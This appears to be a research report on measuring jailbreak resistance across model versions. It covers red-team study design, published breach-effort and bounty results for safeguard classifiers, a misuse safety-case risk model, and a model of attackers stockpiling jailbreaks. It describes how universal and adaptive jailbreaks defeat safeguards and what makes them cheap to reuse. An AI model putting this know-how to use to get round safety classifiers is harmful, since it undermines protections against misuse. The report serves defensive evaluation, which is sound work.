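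| Order of testing | Hours per breach, old version | Hours per breach, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version first | 10 | 9 |
| New version first | 6 | 15 |
| Average | 8 | 12 |

If everyone starts with the old version, as usually happens when a developer tests each release in turn, the new one seems slightly easier to breach. Starting half the testers on each version gives averages of 8 hours for the old version and 12 for the new, which matches the true ratio of 1.5.

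Counterbalancing works only if practice on the old version helps with the new one as much as the reverse. It may not, because testers who know the old version's weaknesses can guess what the developer patched. The evaluator can check by comparing only each tester's first test, here 10 hours against 15, although this discards half the data. Results from the testers who started with the old version are also worth reporting separately, since real adversaries will often have practised on it too.

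A tester shouldn't attack the same goal on both versions, because they would remember what worked. Each tester can attack half of the goals on the old version and the other half on the new one, with the halves swapped for other testers. The confidence interval should reflect the number of testers as well as the number of goals. With eight expert testers and 200 goals, one unusually good tester can produce much of the apparent difference between versions.

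### Why replayed attacks flatter a patched version

The easiest way to test a new version is to rerun the attacks that worked on the old one, but this exaggerates any improvement and can show one where there is none. Suppose a red team tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each prompt has a 10% chance of success on any attempt. About 100 succeed, and the team saves them. If it replays those 100 on the same system, only about ten will succeed again. A developer who replayed them on a new version that was no safer might wrongly conclude that it blocked 90% of known attacks.

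The remedy is to replay the saved attacks on both versions and compare the new results. But the new version may still have an advantage, because its developer could have trained it on those attacks. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the widely circulated wordings.

Retraining can also weaken old attacks by accident. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to 150 small models (1 billion parameters each) and collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Some pairs of models shared the same initial training run and differed only in the random order of the later training examples. Others came from separate runs on the same data.

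Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on its partner in 67% of pairs that shared an initial run, but in only 27% of pairs that didn't. The researchers also took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on its partner. To avoid the selection error described above, they chose the prompts using half of the responses and measured success on the other half. The prompts worked 0.6% less often on a partner from the same initial run and about 7% less often on one from a different initial run.

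Accidental weakening therefore has little effect on average success rates, at least in these models, and hardly matters when an update keeps the same base model. It is more serious for a test that replays only the best attack. The study also found that two models trained the same way can differ by several points in how often attacks succeed. A small improvement may therefore be specific to one training run and disappear when the developer applies the same method again.

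*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on the newer ones. Safety training may have improved, as the researchers suggest, but the developers of the newer models also had more opportunity to prepare for those methods. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how much effort a new attack would take.

A new version that resists existing attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI (NIST's centre for AI testing) reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others, so the result wasn't limited to the tasks they had worked on. To find out whether the upgrade raised the effort needed, they would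 also have had to spend as much time developing attacks against the older model.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

Studies that compare old and new attacks also need to test both on the same goals. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the best adaptive one 41.8%. But the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen from a vulnerable subset. Some of the 20-point gap may come from this difference in cases.

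The red team should therefore replay old attacks on both versions to check that the patches work, and spend equal effort developing new attacks against each version to estimate how hard each is to breach. Trying each set of new attacks on the other version shows whether the update removed weaknesses or only replaced them with different ones.

### A better safeguard or a weaker attacker?

Attackers also change between tests, especially when they are AI models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, using the same panel of five judge models. Across two kinds of attack, the success rate was 5.8% on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on the newest model, Fable 5.1.

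Franco replaced the attacking model with a newer one between testing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain all the differences in results, because the success rate of one attack on child-safety requests fell by nearly half, and a stronger attacker should not succeed less often. The success rate of one-shot persuasion, by contrast, rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco acknowledges that the size of the change is uncertain because nobody reran the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

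Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, so Franco also calculated success rates for answered requests only. The attack that searches through many prompts succeeded in 5.0% of all attempts against Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8. Among answered requests, the gap was narrower, at 9.7% and 10.1%. If a safeguard caused the empty replies, each one used up one of the adversary's attempts and belongs in the time-to-breach curve. An evaluator should leave them out only if they were technical faults.

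Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much attack success depends on the attacker's capability. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using four attacks and 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Stronger models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

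For a typical target, they found

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The next table applies this formula to some example scores.

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 50% | 51% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

If a developer upgrades a model from 62% to 80% and keeps the same attacker, the predicted success rate falls from 31% to 9%. Giving the attacker the same upgrade brings it back to 31%. A longer time to breach may therefore mean only that the tester did not upgrade the attacker along with the model.

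The formula describes a correlation, so it doesn't prove that capability itself protects a model. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to breach than their exam scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to unusually intensive safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. That forecast assumes that a human's exam score stays fixed, although people learn from one goal to the next and can use AI tools.

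Exam scores don't capture every relevant skill. In *Helpful to a Fault*, replacing the attacker and judge models with weaker ones changed average task completion by less than three points. Also replacing the strategist, which plans the attacks, reduced average task completion from 69.7 to 58.8. An evaluator who can't keep the whole attacking system fixed should at least keep the same strategist.

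Testing both versions with both attackers is the most direct way to separate the effect of the update from the effect of a change in attacker. Suppose the old attacker needs a median of 10 attempts to breach the old version and 30 to breach the new one, while the new attacker needs 4 and 12. The new version then takes three times as many attempts with either attacker, and the old attacker needs 2.5 times as many attempts as the new one on either version. A developer who had tested the old version only with the old attacker, and the new version only with the new attacker, would have seen the median rise from 10 to 12 and concluded that the update had achieved almost nothing.

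This requires the developer to keep the old version available. It also leaves open whether the threefold increase comes from the safeguards or from a more capable model. If the safeguards include a separate classifier, the developer can switch it off in both versions and see how much of the increase remains. The source of the increase may not matter to a customer facing today's adversaries, but it affects how long the protection will last, because resistance that depends on the model being more capable than the attacker shrinks whenever adversaries get a better model.

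## What developers and government institutes report about breach effort

Published tests of commercial models seldom separate the strength of the safeguards from the skill of the attacker. Most give a single figure, the hours or dollars an attacker spent before finding a universal jailbreak. This figure indicates adversary effort better than an attack success rate does, but it depends on who attacked, what counted as success and when the testers stopped.

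### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. A jailbreak counted as successful if the model complied with a high share of requests it had learned to refuse. The institute notes that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

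The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert found and applied an already public weakness to breach the earlier model, but had to develop a new method for the later one. If someone published that method and the developer didn't patch it, an attacker might breach the later model in minutes too.

The ratio is also based on only one jailbreak per model. If experts found jailbreaks at a constant hourly rate, the 95% interval for a ratio of 42 would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. Experts' times probably vary less than a constant rate implies, but only repeated tests by several experts could show how much less. The institute doesn't say how many people tried or what would have made them give up.

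Xander Davies, whose team at the institute carries out these attacks, gave more comparisons in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He rounds the times and calls time a "pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
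| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The last row compares a model with itself, so general capability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes the difference to the developer's investment in protecting a narrow set of requests. An expert-hour figure therefore applies only to the domain the experts attacked. The UK AI Security Institute also warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

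Davies adds that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress. Because later models face better attackers, the raw hours understate how much the safeguards improved. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours don't measure most of the work in automated attacks, because a computer does the searching.

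A measurement of breach effort can also go out of date within days. According to The Decoder, researchers in AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to the earlier safeguards. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

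*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports the cost of a breach in dollars. Universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological or cyber attacks cost less than $300 on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 in Grok's weakest domain. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found none below an estimated $14,000. Both results are censored, so the true cost could be slightly above $14,000 or many times that.

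Researchers and developers can disagree about whether a breach has occurred. A researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The time to breach was short only if those outputs count as a breach, which Anthropic disputes.

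### Total hours and hours to the first breach

In 2025, Anthropic published the results of two large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and the accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

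| | Bounty programme | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants, from 405 invited | 339 people |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated total effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Largest prize offered | $15,000 | $20,000 |
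| People who got answers to every question | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Anthropic described the bounty programme as more than 3,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. That total covers all participants, who spent an average of about 26 hours each, compared with about 11 hours in the demo. The bounty programme therefore provides little evidence about what a small team could achieve by working for months.

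Nobody in Anthropic's demo answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, they had worked about 2,600 hours in total before the first success. The winners' own hours would be a better guide to how much time a skilled individual needs, but Anthropic doesn't report them.

The two outcomes are statistically compatible. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demo, 4,720 hours would produce none about 28% of the time. The tests also differed in ways that favoured the demo's attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real adversary would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have patched them.

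The results also depended on the criterion for success. Sharma and colleagues required answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When they required similar detail to the unguarded model, no participant answered more than six. One report seemed to meet the half-detail standard, but it relied on an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Excluding that report is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a time-to-breach curve for the whole system should include it because an adversary would still have had the answers.

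### One breach in 1,736 hours

The most detailed public record of breach effort covers the successors to those classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that Anthropic tested through bounty programmes. The oldest system has separate classifiers for requests and replies. The exchange classifier reads each reply together with its request. The two-stage system sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. The production system uses a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity for the first screening.

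The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Published discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
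| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 33 hours on average for high-risk attacks |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 30 hours |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the production system, but the person who found the one high-risk attack reported spending 30 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, includes the total but omits the 30-hour figure.

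Neither number is the typical time to breach. The 1,736 hours are a total across many people who might have needed different amounts of time, and the 30 hours describe only the person who succeeded. In a survival analysis, each tester who stopped without success would be a censored observation. If 20 testers had worked for at least 30 hours each, the one success at hour 30 would imply that 5% of testers succeed within that time. If only four had worked that long, the figure would be 25%. An evaluator needs every tester's hours to tell these cases apart.

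Cunningham and colleagues also note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four. But a minimum depends heavily on the number of discoveries. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with an average of 30 hours on every system, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30.

The rate per attempt is a fairer measure, and the researchers use it as their main one, but it is based on few high-risk attacks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 50%. The production system may well be the strongest of the four, but a single high-risk attack is too little evidence to establish that.

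Other things changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with scoring guides, and raised the top prize to $35,000. The systems also protected different models. The researchers don't expect the difference in models to matter much for the first two systems because earlier work found that the classifier largely determines robustness.

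Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks in the two-stage test, but expert red teamers outside the programme did find them for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty hunters are a convenient sample and may not resemble a determined adversary.

### Results for a single attempt

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, can show how success grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a prompt-injection success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models as recent as November 2026, but its main safeguard measure is the chance of a breach in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, this chance was 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

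One attempt per goal can't show whether attacks always succeed on a few goals or have the same small chance of succeeding on every goal. The next table gives the range between these extremes, assuming attempts are independent.

| Model | 1 attempt, measured | 10 attempts, possible range | 100 attempts, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 1.4% to 13% | 1.4% to 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 5.7% to 44% | 5.7% to 99.7% |

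GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to breach on the first attempt. The ranges overlap so much that the order could reverse by the tenth.

### From red-team hours to risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know if the effort required to breach its safeguards would stop anyone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an invented developer could argue that it would. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need weeks of help from a model to cause large-scale harm.

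The argument takes the developer from red-team results to an estimate of risk in five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would ask.
2. Each red teamer tries to get answers, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.
3. The developer adds the cost of account bans. Red teamers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have lost one, their recorded time goes up by the time a separate team needed to get a new account past identity checks.
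4. The developer combines the curves and stretches the novice's timetable accordingly. If a novice with an unguarded model would reach a certain chance of success after 20 days, and evading the safeguards for the same requests takes 40 days, the novice now reaches that chance after 60.
5. Experts estimate how many people try each year and how long each would persist, and the developer calculates how many would last long enough to succeed.

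In symbols, let p(t) be the chance of success after time t, f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, a the number of people who try each year and D the damage from one success. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with the safeguarded model and again with no model at all. The difference is the risk that the model adds. (As printed, the paper's formula for the second case uses the success curve of the unguarded model. Taken literally, that would make no safeguarded model ever appear to add risk.)

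Suppose that 20 people try each year, that anyone who completes the work has a 10% chance of success, and that nobody could succeed without the model. With an unguarded model, the work takes 20 days and 60% of people would persist that long. The expected number of successes is then 20 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 1.2 a year. With safeguards, the work takes 60 days. If 5% would persist that long, the expected number falls to 0.1 a year.

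The weakest step is the estimate of how long people would persist. Red teaming can show that an attack takes 60 days, but not whether 5% or 15% of real attackers would carry on that long. The expected number of successes is 0.1 at 5% and 0.3 at 15%. There is little evidence with which to check the experts' guess, because people who attempt large-scale harm are rare and secretive.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and recommend making each assumption conservative. For example, the red team should be more competent than the novices it represents, so that it needs fewer hours than they would. They also warn that too much caution could cause false alarms. A developer could at least publish the result for several persistence estimates, and state how many people would have to persist before the risk crossed the developer's limit.

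### Costly to find, cheap to reuse

The fourth step assumes that every adversary has to do the work of evading the safeguards, but with a universal jailbreak, one person can do it once for everyone. If an expert spends seven hours finding a method and then uses it for 200 requests, the discovery time averages about two minutes per request. If 50 people share the method and make 200 requests each, the average falls to about two and a half seconds. In the example with 20 people, publishing such a method would cut the 60 days back to about 20 and return the expected number of successes to 1.2 a year.

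Clymer and colleagues rely on quick repairs when safeguards fail after release. The developer they describe keeps its red team working after release, searches the internet for jailbreaks, buys them on black markets, and restricts access if it can't fix a problem within a month. In one simulation where safeguards fail completely, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need time to make use of the model, so a one-month deadline is short enough. A month would be too long for harm that takes only a few days, and they leave such threats to future work.

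Repairs also require the developer to know about the jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that attackers may save their strongest methods for more capable models, in which case today's tests overestimate the safeguards. Its model supposes that the chance of a jailbreak still working halves every h months, while the value of using it grows by one unit for each time τ in which AI capability doubles. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

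U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay, h / ln 2 − τ, or no delay if this is negative. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, from the research group METR's estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value, compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
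| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

An attacker therefore gains much by holding back a jailbreak only if jailbreaks last about a year or more. The model also assumes that an attacker can use a jailbreak only once. Someone who could use it quietly now and reuse it later would have less reason to wait. The essay offers no direct evidence of stockpiles, although secret stockpiles would leave little trace. By the same reasoning, a participant in a bounty programme might keep a method that is worth more than the prize.

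The evidence on how long jailbreaks last is still rough. 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of jailbreaks, found that 130 methods from its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though it had to cut the Fable 5 test short. Known methods evidently stop working quickly when a developer tries to block them. A secret method should last longer, because the developer can't train against it directly.

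Account bans hinder finding a new attack more than reusing a known one. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the production classifiers to find one high-risk attack, and most searches of that kind would trigger many alerts. An adversary who already has a method that works 90% of the time would fail about 20 times in 200 requests. If each failure carries a 5% chance of suspension, as in the earlier examples, that adversary still has a 36% chance of completing all 200 requests on one account.

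Reusing a known jailbreak can still take skill. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It scores "discoverability", or how easily an adversary can obtain the method, separately from "ease of weaponization", or how much effort it takes to turn a known method into a working attack. A method that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, and one that is already public gets the full score. If someone posts a method online, its discoverability score can rise suddenly while its ease of weaponization score stays the same.

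Some jailbreaks make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that disguise requests and replies to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. An expert could spot many of the wrong answers, but a novice might have to test every answer, which could take much longer than the jailbreak. The hours that red teamers report don't include this work. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that adversaries could find others that reduce accuracy less.
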